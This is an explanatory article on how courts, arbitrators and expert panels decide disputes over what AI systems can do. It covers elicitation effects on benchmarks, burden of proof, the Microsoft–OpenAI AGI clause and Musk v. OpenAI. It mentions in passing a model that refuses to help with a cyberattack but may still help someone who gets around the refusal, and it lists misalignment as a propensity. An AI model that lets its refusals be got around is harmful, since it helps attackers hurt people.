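# Settling disputes over AI capability in courts, arbitration and expert panels

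## What these disputes are about and who decides them

A dispute over AI capability is a disagreement, with legal consequences, about what an AI system can do. Such disputes arise under contracts that tie payment to performance, in lawsuits over what a seller told customers or investors, and under regulations that impose duties relating to powerful models. Someone with authority over the parties then has to decide a technical question on which engineers may disagree.

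Three invented cases show the range of these disputes. In the first, a logistics company agrees to pay for a model that reads shipping invoices if it extracts 95 percent of the fields correctly. The company's staff measure 88 percent, and the company withholds payment. The developer replies that the staff wrote a careless prompt and allowed only one attempt per invoice. In the second, an investor puts $20 million into a start-up whose software supposedly drafts contracts without human help, then learns that paralegals did most of the drafting. The founder insists that the software could have done it all along. In the third, a regulator finds that a new model can guide an amateur through an attack on a power company's network. The developer objects that the regulator's testers were professionals and that an amateur would have failed.

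The regulator's case has a close counterpart in European law. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model that meets the Act's condition for "systemic risk" (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models) to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and presents no such risk.

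### What a system can do, tends to do and will do

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system can, or cannot, do a given task under stated conditions. People often confuse it with a claim about the system's tendencies. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

A capable system can fail because of its tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased about gender or age, and so makes poor assignments it could have avoided. In the paper's statistical model, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity such as risk aversion helps only within a certain range, because too little makes a system reckless and too much stops it from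 acting.

So a failed test does not by itself establish inability. Suppose the invoice model leaves every doubtful field blank. It may well be able to read those fields, though a buyer who paid for 95 percent correct fields has little reason to care. A regulator might care a great deal, because a model that can help with an attack but refuses may still help someone who gets around the refusal. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models distinguishes capabilities from propensities, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. It . counts offensive cyber skill as a capability, and unreliability and misalignment with human intent as propensities. Complaints will often mix the two. Mealey's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal news service, reported in October that Texas had sued OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting the safety of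 ChatGPT, and "safety" covers both what a chatbot can produce and what it usually produces.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* forecasts that if progress continues at its current rate, AI systems will by 2030 complete well-defined software tasks that take human engineers several days. No test run on the day of publication could have shown whether this forecast was true. A court can still ask whether the speaker believed a forecast and had grounds for it, but those questions are about the speaker. A capability claim, by contrast, has a reference date, which is the date as of which the disputed fact must be true, whatever happened later. If the start-up's software became able to draft contracts a year after the investment, the founder's earlier statement was still false when the investor relied on it.

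### Why "can" depends on elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers spend on getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, further training and the number of attempts they allow. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They distinguish competence, which stays the same from one test to the next, from performance, which varies with the conditions. Elicitation matters because a model that scores badly under a bad prompt may still be competent.

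Good scores can mislead too. A chatbot told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 plus 34 right without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin also cite the less artificial case of BERT, an older language model that did well on standard tests of logical inference largely through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

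Test conditions can greatly change a model's score. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 19.5 on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, when each answer was limited to 192 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a limit of 768 tokens it scored 78.0, because it had room to finish its reasoning. For a larger model in the same family, extra training raised the score from 1.0 to 14.0 under the short limit but lowered it from 24.0 to 14.5 under the long one. Two experts who tested that model under different limits could honestly give a court opposite answers about whether it had improved.

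Those are small models on an easy test, and a competent expert would probably spot the problem. The effect is less uniform in frontier models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports tests that gave leading models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about the same, though the researchers used only 12 of its problems. Larger budgets added just 0.3 points each on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and HealthBench, a medical one.

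Repeated attempts raised scores on all five benchmarks where the team measured them, by between 6 and 17 points. The details of the procedure matter for a dispute. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told after each attempt whether its answer was right, but only 9 when it was not. The logistics company could never provide that feedback, because it bought the model to find out what was on the invoices.

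On tasks in which a model acts over many steps, elicitation can affect results more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 result from the evaluation group METR in which elicitation made much more difference than the model version.

It is therefore easier to prove that an AI system can do something than that it cannot. A reliable success shows that the system has the ability, provided luck and memorisation have been ruled out. After a failure, someone can always object that a tester who tried harder might have succeeded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and treats the worst behaviour testers find as only a lower bound on the worst possible.

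Some rules specify in advance how much effort must go into eliciting a model's capabilities. The EU Code of Practice, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched both to the people who might misuse the model and to its expected use. If a commercial contract has no such term, the decision-maker must work out whether the parties had in mind the efforts of an ordinary clerk or those of the developer's best engineer.

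### Facts, law and proof

That last problem is mostly a question of law. A question of fact is about what happened or what is true, such as how many fields the model extracted correctly in March and with what prompt. A question of law is about which rule applies and what it means. The meaning of a contract's words is usually a question of law, although an ambiguous term can raise a factual question about what the parties intended. In a jury trial, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides questions of fact. Appeal courts review legal rulings afresh but defer heavily to findings of fact, so a mistaken finding about what a model could do may be very hard to overturn.

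American federal courts offer a jury in most civil suits for money damages, but the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the largest disputes over company sales, sits without one. Most other countries rarely or never use juries in commercial cases. A judge sitting alone normally has to give reasons, but civil juries mostly do not, so later litigants learn little from their verdicts about how the jurors weighed the technical evidence.

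The burden of proof is the duty to prove a fact, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence falls short. It usually falls on the party making the claim. If the developer of the invoice model sues for its fee, it will normally have to prove that the model reached 95 percent, but if the logistics company has already paid and sues for a refund, the company will normally have to prove that the model fell short. If two plausible test protocols give different scores, who bears the burden may decide the case.

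Article 52 puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text, the Commission must reject the developer's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the developer "was not able to demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risk. If current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability, a developer who argues that its model lacks one will find this nearly impossible to prove. It would do better to argue from features that testers can verify.

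How strong the proof must be is a separate matter. Most civil cases in the United States use the preponderance of the evidence, under which a fact is established if it is more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is stricter and requires that the fact be highly probable; American courts demand it, for example, of someone who wants to invalidate an issued patent. Criminal convictions need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a judge ends up thinking it 65 percent likely that the start-up's founder knowingly lied about the software. The investor wins a civil suit on that point under the ordinary standard, and a prosecutor with the same evidence loses. (These probabilities concern the decision-maker's confidence. They have nothing to do with the 95 percent in the invoice contract, which measures the model.)

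### Courts, arbitrators and experts

A court gets its authority from the state. It can order an unwilling party to hand over documents and compel witnesses to appear. Its hearings and judgments are mostly public, and the loser can usually appeal.

Arbitration is a binding private trial before decision-makers whom the parties choose. The arbitrators' power comes from the parties' agreement, typically a clause in the original contract, and courts enforce the result after only very limited review. The parties can appoint an arbitrator who understands machine learning, which they cannot do with a judge, and can often keep the proceedings confidential.

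In expert determination, the parties agree that a specialist will decide one defined technical or accounting question, such as whether the model reached 95 percent on an agreed set of invoices. The specialist has none of the powers of a judge or arbitrator, and how far a court may later reopen the answer depends largely on the contract. This process suits the invoice dispute if the parties agree on the test and disagree only about the score. It would be a poor fit for the investor's case, which depends on what the founder knew and said. The regulator's case begins before a public authority, and judges normally get involved only if the developer challenges the authority's decision.

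### How much direct precedent exists

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) provides the best available count of American cases. Yu, Hutson and two colleagues searched the US government's public database of federal court opinions up to April 2026 and found 727 that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559. The team developed its categories by hand on small batches of cases, then used GPT-5 to sort the rest. A manual check of 50 opinions gave an agreement score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

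The largest group, 217 opinions, concerned AI as a tool of litigation, typically a party who had filed documents written by a chatbot. That leaves 342:

| Subject of the dispute | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection, including misleading claims to investors | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 |
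| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 |

Few of these disputes concern what an AI system could do. Yu and Hutson count about 14 investor and shareholder suits that allege securities fraud or misleading capability claims, and federal agencies have brought some similar cases against companies that exaggerated their AI. Of the 342 opinions, 136 refer to the technology only as "AI". Yu and Hutson found no litigation over the certification of AI as safe.

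Many suits also end before anyone examines the facts. A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, meaning a concrete injury of its own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, and a defendant with an arbitration clause can have the dispute moved out of court. Yu and Hutson report that such threshold issues "often" disposed of claims, but they give no rate. In October 2026, Mealey's reported that a magistrate judge had advised dismissing a suit over an alleged computer-rigged horse-betting scheme in New York, partly for lack of standing. Even a case that survives may produce an opinion only on a motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Such an opinion can discuss an overstated product at length without determining what the product could do.

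The count leaves out state courts, including the Delaware Court of Chancery, and it cannot capture confidential arbitrations or expert determinations, where contract disputes like the invoice case may well end up. *Judge AI* (2026), an experiment in which a language model decided cases previously given to human judges, notes that the vast majority of cases settle or otherwise end without a published opinion. Appellate rulings, which bind lower courts, are even scarcer. Bloomberg Government's *Appellate AI Litigation Explosion Hinges on Three SCOTUS Opinions* (2025) counted 69 federal appellate opinions since 2016 that mentioned AI at all, 41 of them from 2024 and 2025. A lawyer with a capability dispute will therefore find some guidance on exaggerated sales claims but very little on how to decide whether a model met a target or has a dangerous ability.

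The nearest comparisons are three older kinds of case in which judges had to settle hard technical or commercial facts between rival experts. In disputes over material adverse change clauses, which let a buyer refuse to complete a purchase if the company has suffered severe and lasting damage, judges have had to decide how bad a shortfall must be. In disputes over earnouts, which are further payments owed to a business's sellers if it reaches a milestone, they have had to decide whether a defined result arrived on time. In disputes over enablement, the requirement that a patent teach skilled readers to make and use everything it claims, they have had to decide how far a few successes can support a broad claim. A dispute over an AI model can raise all three problems.

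## Writing a capability claim that can be decided

All three kinds of case start from a written text, and its wording shapes the dispute. If the invoice contract had specified a set of invoices, a prompt and a number of attempts, the logistics company and the developer would have had little to argue about.

The best-known attempt to write an AI capability into a contract was much looser. From 2019 to 2026, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI depended partly on when OpenAI achieved "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

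### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. In the same post, it described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. Software could outperform people at most office jobs without being a world expert in anything, so it might well meet the first definition but not the second.

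The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in a trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short news item, reports that the 36-page agreement used the charter's definition but changed "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". A lawyer could argue that the difference matters, because a collection of specialised programs might together satisfy the charter, while the contract seems to require one system that meets the definition on its own.

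According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft risked losing access to later technology if the board did so. OpenAI would therefore have applied a vague test to its own product and stood to gain if the product passed.

In December 2024, The Information reported a second definition, from a 2023 agreement that tied AGI to profit. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. TechRepublic's account differs slightly, presenting profitability as an alternative to a declaration by the board.

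An accountant can only add up profits that a company has already earned, so a figure in dollars is less precise than it looks next to the charter. The "ability" to generate profits is a forecast, and it depends on prices and competitors as well as on the software. A modest model attached to a large advertising business might qualify while a much better one in a price war never does. The test makes more sense as protection for investors, since Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could pay those investors in full.

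Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the company was on the verge of being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it.

In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. A good deal depended on the verdict:

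- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive position of its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, would run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived.

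OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would choose the panel, how many members it would have or what would make them independent, although the choice of members can decide a case like this. It also did not describe the evidence they would see, the burden of proof, any deadline or any route to a court. It did not restate the definition of AGI, so readers cannot tell whether the panel would have applied the charter's words, the profit figure or something newer. The only clear point of procedure is that OpenAI had to declare AGI first, and it mentioned no way for Microsoft to start the process.

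On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, published by OpenAI (2026), that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same", but again they did not repeat the definition. Two months later they amended the deal. Under the new terms, set out in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI (2026)), OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the journalist Mary Jo Foley both concluded that the clause was dead (Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

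### Why the parties gave up the trigger

The companies gave general reasons for the amendment. OpenAI wrote that it would simplify the partnership and give both sides flexibility, certainty and greater predictability, but gave no reason for dropping the AGI condition in particular.

Everything beyond that is inference, and several explanations fit. One analyst quoted by Foley thought the new deal would help distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in. Another thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. OpenAI also wanted to sell through other cloud companies, and Foley reports that Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon. On any of these accounts, the AGI condition may simply have been removed along with the exclusivity it limited.

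Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a study of how to judge claims about AGI, cautions that the public documents do not show that anyone found the trigger unworkable, or whether the panel keeps any function. The words "certainty" and "predictability" would fit if the lawyers had recognised that nobody could apply the clause, but companies use those words about most amendments.

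Other well-advised companies were still considering contract terms tied to AGI. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment might depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing. The terms were still under negotiation. The listing, at least, would have been a condition anyone could check.

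The parties twice rewrote the terms around the AGI trigger, and by April 2026 they preferred dates and a cap. This history doesn't prove that an AGI trigger cannot work.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued in a California state court in February 2024. He asked the court to decide whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was AGI. He alleged that it was, and that it therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court in August.

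The federal case went to trial in spring 2026 on other questions. Musk's remaining claims were that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a commercial business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. AGI was part of the background, because OpenAI's mission was to make AGI benefit humanity. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" in the way some patent disputes are, according to The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*. She also barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

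On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). The jury was advisory, so its findings did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day (AP, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise or whether GPT-4 was AGI.

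Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to a trial about charitable promises rather than GPT-4.

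Parties who want a ruling on what a model can do should therefore make that question hard to avoid. A contract can require a party to object within, say, 60 days of a test and send the objection straight to whoever will decide it.

### What a decidable claim must fix

A capability claim is decidable if competent people who disagree about the answer would still agree on how to find it. Such a claim needs at least nine details. The table shows how the invoice contract could have included them.

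| Detail | Argument it prevents | Possible term in the invoice contract |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer tests a newer model than the one it delivered | The release installed on 1 March, with its settings on record |
| Reference date | The model improved, or got worse, after the deadline | Performance on 31 March |
| Tasks | Each side picks examples that suit it | 1,000 invoices drawn at random from last year's files, none of them seen by the developer |
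| Comparison group | "As good as a person" could mean a trainee or an expert | None, because the target is a fixed percentage |
| Tools | One side adds software or a better prompt | The prompt in the contract's appendix and no other software |
| Attempts | The developer reports the best of several tries | One per invoice |
| Cost | The model passes only at a price nobody would pay | At most five cents per invoice |
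| Scorer | Each side marks its own test | An outside accounting firm, using an answer key that both sides approved |
| Pass mark | The parties dispute what counts as correct | 95 percent of all fields, with a blank counted as an error |

The last entry deals with the model that leaves doubtful fields empty, because it counts reluctance and inability alike as failure.

Other disputes need different entries. The regulator worried about attacks on a power company might choose people with no security training as the comparison group, and allow as many attempts as such a person could make in a month. The start-up's investor could have asked the start-up to draft 200 contracts on a recorded system with no paralegal logged in.

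The charter's definition of AGI leaves almost all of this open. "Humans" might mean average workers or the best in each trade. "Most economically valuable work" might mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and the result could depend on which measure is used. A system could "outperform" an accountant by being more accurate, or by being slightly worse and a hundred times cheaper. The definition requires high autonomy but leaves open how much supervision is too much.

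### How both sides can be right about "can"

Of the nine details, the number of attempts may be the easiest to overlook, and it can reverse the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 30 percent of single attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 0.7, so ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97.

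A buyer and a seller can agree on how often a model succeeds at a task and still disagree about whether it "can" do the task. If the model succeeds on 30 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The seller says on that basis that it can do the task. The buyer says that it cannot, because it fails 70 percent of the time. Stricter readings of "can" might require success in more than half of ten attempts, which happens about 5 percent of the time, or in all ten, which happens about once in 170,000 sets of ten.

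Which interpretation is fair depends on what happens to the failed attempts. A programmer who can check each answer automatically may be happy to throw nine of them away. If each attempt costs $4 and checking is free, a success would cost about $13 on average. The logistics company has no such check, so it can't use a correct reading mixed in with nine wrong ones. A single success might be enough for an attacker, unless the failed attempts set off an alarm.

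The calculation also requires a 30 percent chance of success on this particular task at every attempt, which a 30 percent average across a benchmark doesn't establish. A model might solve three tasks out of ten every time and never solve the other seven, so ten attempts would leave its score at 30 percent. Real models fall in between, and the gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured from repeated attempts were far smaller than a jump from 30 to 97 percent. An expert who applies the formula to a benchmark average will probably overstate what the model can do.

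### Scoring the charter and the profit test

Aguilera Briones's DAF-AGI framework is a method for judging definitions of AGI. It comes from design science, a style of research that builds a tool for a practical problem and then evaluates how well the tool serves its purpose. The framework is meant for public adjudication, so a definition should let independent, competent evaluators settle whether a given system meets it. The framework grades a definition low, partial or high on each of five criteria and deliberately gives no total score.

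In the paper, Aguilera Briones shows why the definition matters, using the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed if the test is performance on chosen tasks, but it fails if the system must match the same adult across a full profile of mental abilities, because the models in the 2025 study behind that approach had severe gaps in long-term memory. Newer models might do better, but the two tests would still measure different things.

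The charter's definition scores "partial" on all five criteria. Aguilera Briones does not score contractual triggers, so the last column of the table shows how the profit test, as The Information reported it, scores under the same rules.

| Criterion | Charter definition | Reported profit test |
|---|---|---|
| Can evaluators run a test and agree on the result? | Partial: measurable in principle, but the range of occupations is open | Partial: profits are countable, but an "ability" to earn them is not |
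| Does it require breadth? | Partial: it covers "most" work, but someone must still choose the occupations | Low: one lucrative product would be enough |
| Is it explicit about autonomy? | Partial: it requires autonomy but gives no condition to check | Low: it is silent |
| Is the standard of comparison precise? | Partial: human workers, of unstated skill and cost | High: a sum of money |
| Does the rule keep its meaning over time? | Partial: no procedure for updating the list of occupations | Partial: the sum depends on what OpenAI owes investors |

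The profit test is a poor definition of general intelligence, and regulators should not use it. In a contract, though, a trigger that ignores breadth and autonomy would have served Microsoft well if it mainly wanted its return. The test's real defect is in the first row. Replacing "has the ability to generate" with "has earned, according to audited accounts" would fix it, because an accounting firm could then decide the question.

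The framework also includes an ungraded audit of who controls the definition: who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone outside can verify or appeal it, and who may change the rule. In the Microsoft deal, OpenAI at first wrote the definition, had an interest in the verdict and issued it. The 2025 panel changed only who certified the result, and the two companies could still rewrite everything by agreement.

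The grades are limited evidence. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other evaluators would give the same grades. The three-grade scale is also coarse. Five "partials" could describe a definition that needs one more sentence or one that needs ten more pages, and the charter's definition is closer to the second. Someone drafting a contract will get more from the nine details, and can then use the audit to check who controls the definition's wording.

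### The case for leaving it vague

Precise terms are expensive to draft because lawyers and engineers have to imagine how a test could go wrong. The parties may also fall out over details that never matter. A vague term postpones the work and the arguments, and since most contracts never produce a lawsuit, the parties may avoid both altogether.

Vague terms also stay useful longer. OpenAI's best language model in early 2019 was GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. Any test based on that year's benchmarks would have become obsolete, as technical milestones in earnouts sometimes do, and models would have passed it long before Microsoft accepted that they were AGI. A phrase such as "most economically valuable work" at least remained relevant to what the parties cared about. Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition meant only to give people a shared vocabulary can be vaguer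 than one used in adjudication. In 2019 the clause may have needed to do little more than provide that vocabulary, so that Microsoft knew roughly what it was not buying.

The record offers some support for this view. The clause lasted almost seven years, and the two companies dealt with its problems by renegotiating. A precise trigger that took effect at the wrong time could have done more damage.

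Courts regularly decide in hindsight what counts as "reasonable efforts" or a "material adverse change", with earlier rulings and ordinary business practice to guide them. There is no such body of practice for AGI, and experts disagree about what the word means even when they agree about what a model did. American courts can refuse to enforce a term that is too uncertain to apply, although they try to avoid doing so. A verdict on AGI is also all or nothing, so a judge who thinks a system is most of the way to AGI cannot impose only part of the consequences.

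Vagueness also causes more trouble as the event gets closer. In 2019 nobody expected to invoke the clause soon. Once Altman reportedly thought a declaration was near and Nadella did not, the uncertainty became a bargaining tool, and the side with the power to declare had the advantage.

A contract can combine the two approaches by using a broad term to state its purpose, attaching a precise test that the parties update every year, and setting a date on which the rights change even if the parties fail to agree. The October 2025 deal partly did this by limiting Microsoft's research rights to 2030, so a deadlocked panel could not have extended them forever. If the parties leave the meaning of a term to someone's judgment, they should specify exactly how they will choose that person, because the looser the term, the more the result depends on who applies it.

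## Choosing a court, arbitrators or an expert

Once the parties have a testable claim, they need someone to apply the test and someone to rule on anything the test does not cover. They usually have much choice about who does this only if they have a contract. The investor's fraud claim will go to court unless the investment agreement contains an arbitration clause. The logistics company and its developer, however, can choose a court, arbitrators or an expert, or divide the work among them.

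| | Court | Arbitrators | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to get evidence | Can compel the parties and outsiders | Can order the parties to produce evidence, but often need a court's help with outsiders | Can ask only for what the contract obliges the parties to provide |
| Technical skill | Usually a generalist judge or a jury | The parties can choose specialists | A specialist, though rarely in law |
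| Secrecy | Mostly public, but a judge can seal trade secrets | Usually private, until someone goes to court over the award | Usually private, until someone goes to court over the result |
| Speed | Months to years | Often a year or more | Weeks, if nobody contests the expert's role |
| Cost | The state pays the judge; the parties pay lawyers and witnesses | The parties pay the arbitrators as well | Often a single professional's fee |
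| Precedent | Published rulings guide later cases | None | None |
| Effect on outsiders | Others can sometimes use a finding against the loser | Mostly limited to the parties | Limited to the parties |
| Review | Appeal | Very narrow | Depends on the contract and on whether the point is one of fact or law |

The power to get evidence matters more for AI than for most products. Suppose the invoice developer built its software on a frontier model rented from a larger company. The logs showing which version answered on 31 March belong to that company, which has no contract with the customer. A court can order the company to produce them, while an expert can only request them. American arbitrators can summon an outsider to a hearing and tell it to bring documents, but several federal appeals courts do not let them demand documents beforehand.

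Developers that sell the same model to many customers have a reason to prefer arbitration. If a developer fully litigates in an American court whether its model can read invoices, and loses, a judge can sometimes stop it from contesting that point against another customer. An arbitral award seldom has this effect. Private decisions also don't fill the gap in precedent, so each new pair of parties has to argue about elicitation from the beginning.

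An expert is usually cheap. In *Pazos v. AdaptHealth LLC* (Wallace, 2024), a Delaware case over the sale of a diabetes supplies company, the accountant who settled the price charged $44,550. The seller then spent more than two years unsuccessfully challenging the result in court.

### How little courts review an award

The Federal Arbitration Act governs most commercial arbitration in the United States. Section 10 allows a court to set aside an award obtained by corruption or fraud. A court may also set an award aside if an arbitrator was evidently partial, or if the arbitrators committed misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence, or exceeded their powers, but not because they made an ordinary mistake.

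Parties can't use a contract to add to the grounds on which the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court overturn an award. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant had agreed that a judge could also overturn the award for legal error, but the US Supreme Court held that the Act's grounds are exclusive. It left open broader review under state law, which the highest courts of California and Texas have since allowed. In England, by contrast, the Arbitration Act lets a party appeal on a point of law with the court's permission, unless the parties have excluded such appeals, as the rules of several arbitral institutions do.

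*Garda USA, Inc. et al. v. SPX Corporation*, a dispute over a company's working capital, shows how much error the American standard tolerates. A Delaware judge disagreed with the arbitrator's reading of the contract but considered it a "mere error of law", a risk the parties had accepted when they chose arbitration.

In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* (Traynor, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the rules on partiality and evidence. The sellers of a video game company claimed an earnout of up to $30 million, and an accountant at BDO, acting as arbitrator, awarded them nothing. They then learned that the buyer's lawyers had been discussing another job with BDO. The court upheld the award because a party must show an undisclosed relationship that is "powerfully suggestive of bias", and emails about work that never materialised did not come close to meeting that standard.

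Traynor also relied on an earlier case in which BDO, as arbitrator, had refused to consider an inventory write-down that one side said was worth $200 million. The court had found no misconduct, even if BDO was wrong, because the arbitrator was entitled to decide what to consider. A court would probably also find no misconduct if an arbitrator refused to let a developer rerun a test with a larger token budget.

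People who can evaluate frontier models have often worked for, or invested in, the few companies that build them. Parties should therefore insist on full disclosure before they appoint anyone, because an award is very hard to overturn. They should also consider how much depends on a single decision. A buyer may accept the risk of an uncorrectable mistake about one month's invoices, but a mistake about a term like Microsoft's could affect years of licence rights.

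### Telling an expert from an arbitrator

These protections for awards do not extend to an expert's decision, at least in Delaware, so the loser has an incentive to dispute whether the contract provided for arbitration or an expert's decision. The leading analysis is the Court of Chancery's opinion in *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC*, by Laster (2018). The parties to a $1.56 billion merger disagreed about the treatment of $40 million in tax deductions. Their contract sent such disputes to the accounting firm Ernst & Young "as an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator". The seller wanted to show the accountants early term sheets that supported its view.

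An arbitrator could have decided whether to look at them. Laster held that an expert could not, because an expert has only the authority the contract gives, and this contract ruled out such evidence. The test is how much authority the parties gave the decision-maker. A typical expert answers a specific factual question within a specialist field, while an arbitrator decides all the factual and legal issues needed to resolve the case and can award a remedy.

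The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach five years later in a dispute over share options (Traynor (2023), in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc.*). The contract assigned disputes about its meaning to a committee of the company's board. The court found that this was not arbitration because the clause set out no procedure for either side to present its case, covered only one kind of question and did not allow the committee to grant relief.

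The label a contract gives a decision-maker counts for less than drafters might expect. In *ArchKey v. Mona* (2023), the contract said that an accountant "shall act as an arbitrator". According to *An Arbitration by Any Other Name Is Still an Arbitration* (2024), a review of the cases by the law firm Sidley, Laster still treated the process as an expert determination because everything else in the clause described a routine price adjustment. To create an arbitration, the parties would have had to do more, such as naming an arbitral organisation and a set of rules. The next year, in *Cedres v. Geoffrey Services*, another judge found that someone the contract called an expert was really an arbitrator. That contract gave the "expert" all issues about payment and provided for a preliminary conference and written submissions. Mondaq's *Calling Your Accountant an Arbitrator Doesn't Make It So*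 reports a more recent Delaware ruling that follows *ArchKey*.

A party can still lose the argument that its contract calls only for an expert if it makes that argument too late. The sellers in the Stillfront case raised it in the Supreme Court, but their lawyer had already conceded in the lower court that the parties had agreed to arbitrate. Traynor held them to that concession, so the accountant could also decide their claim that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

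Outside Delaware, the distinction may not exist. Laster cites a national survey in which only 24 American states still recognised it, and federal appeals courts disagree about it. An AI contract that relies on the distinction needs to specify the governing law.

### When a court can overturn an expert

In Delaware, how closely a court reviews an expert's decision depends on what the expert decided. *Terrell* concerned a former director who believed he held options on about a million shares under two early agreements. The company argued that a later agreement had cancelled them, which would have left him with options on 14,285. The board committee sided with the company and gave no reasons. The Supreme Court held that a judge must read the agreement afresh, because the committee had answered a purely legal question. Traynor explained that when an appraiser values property within the appraiser's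 own field, by contrast, a court looks only for fraud, bad faith or similar misconduct.

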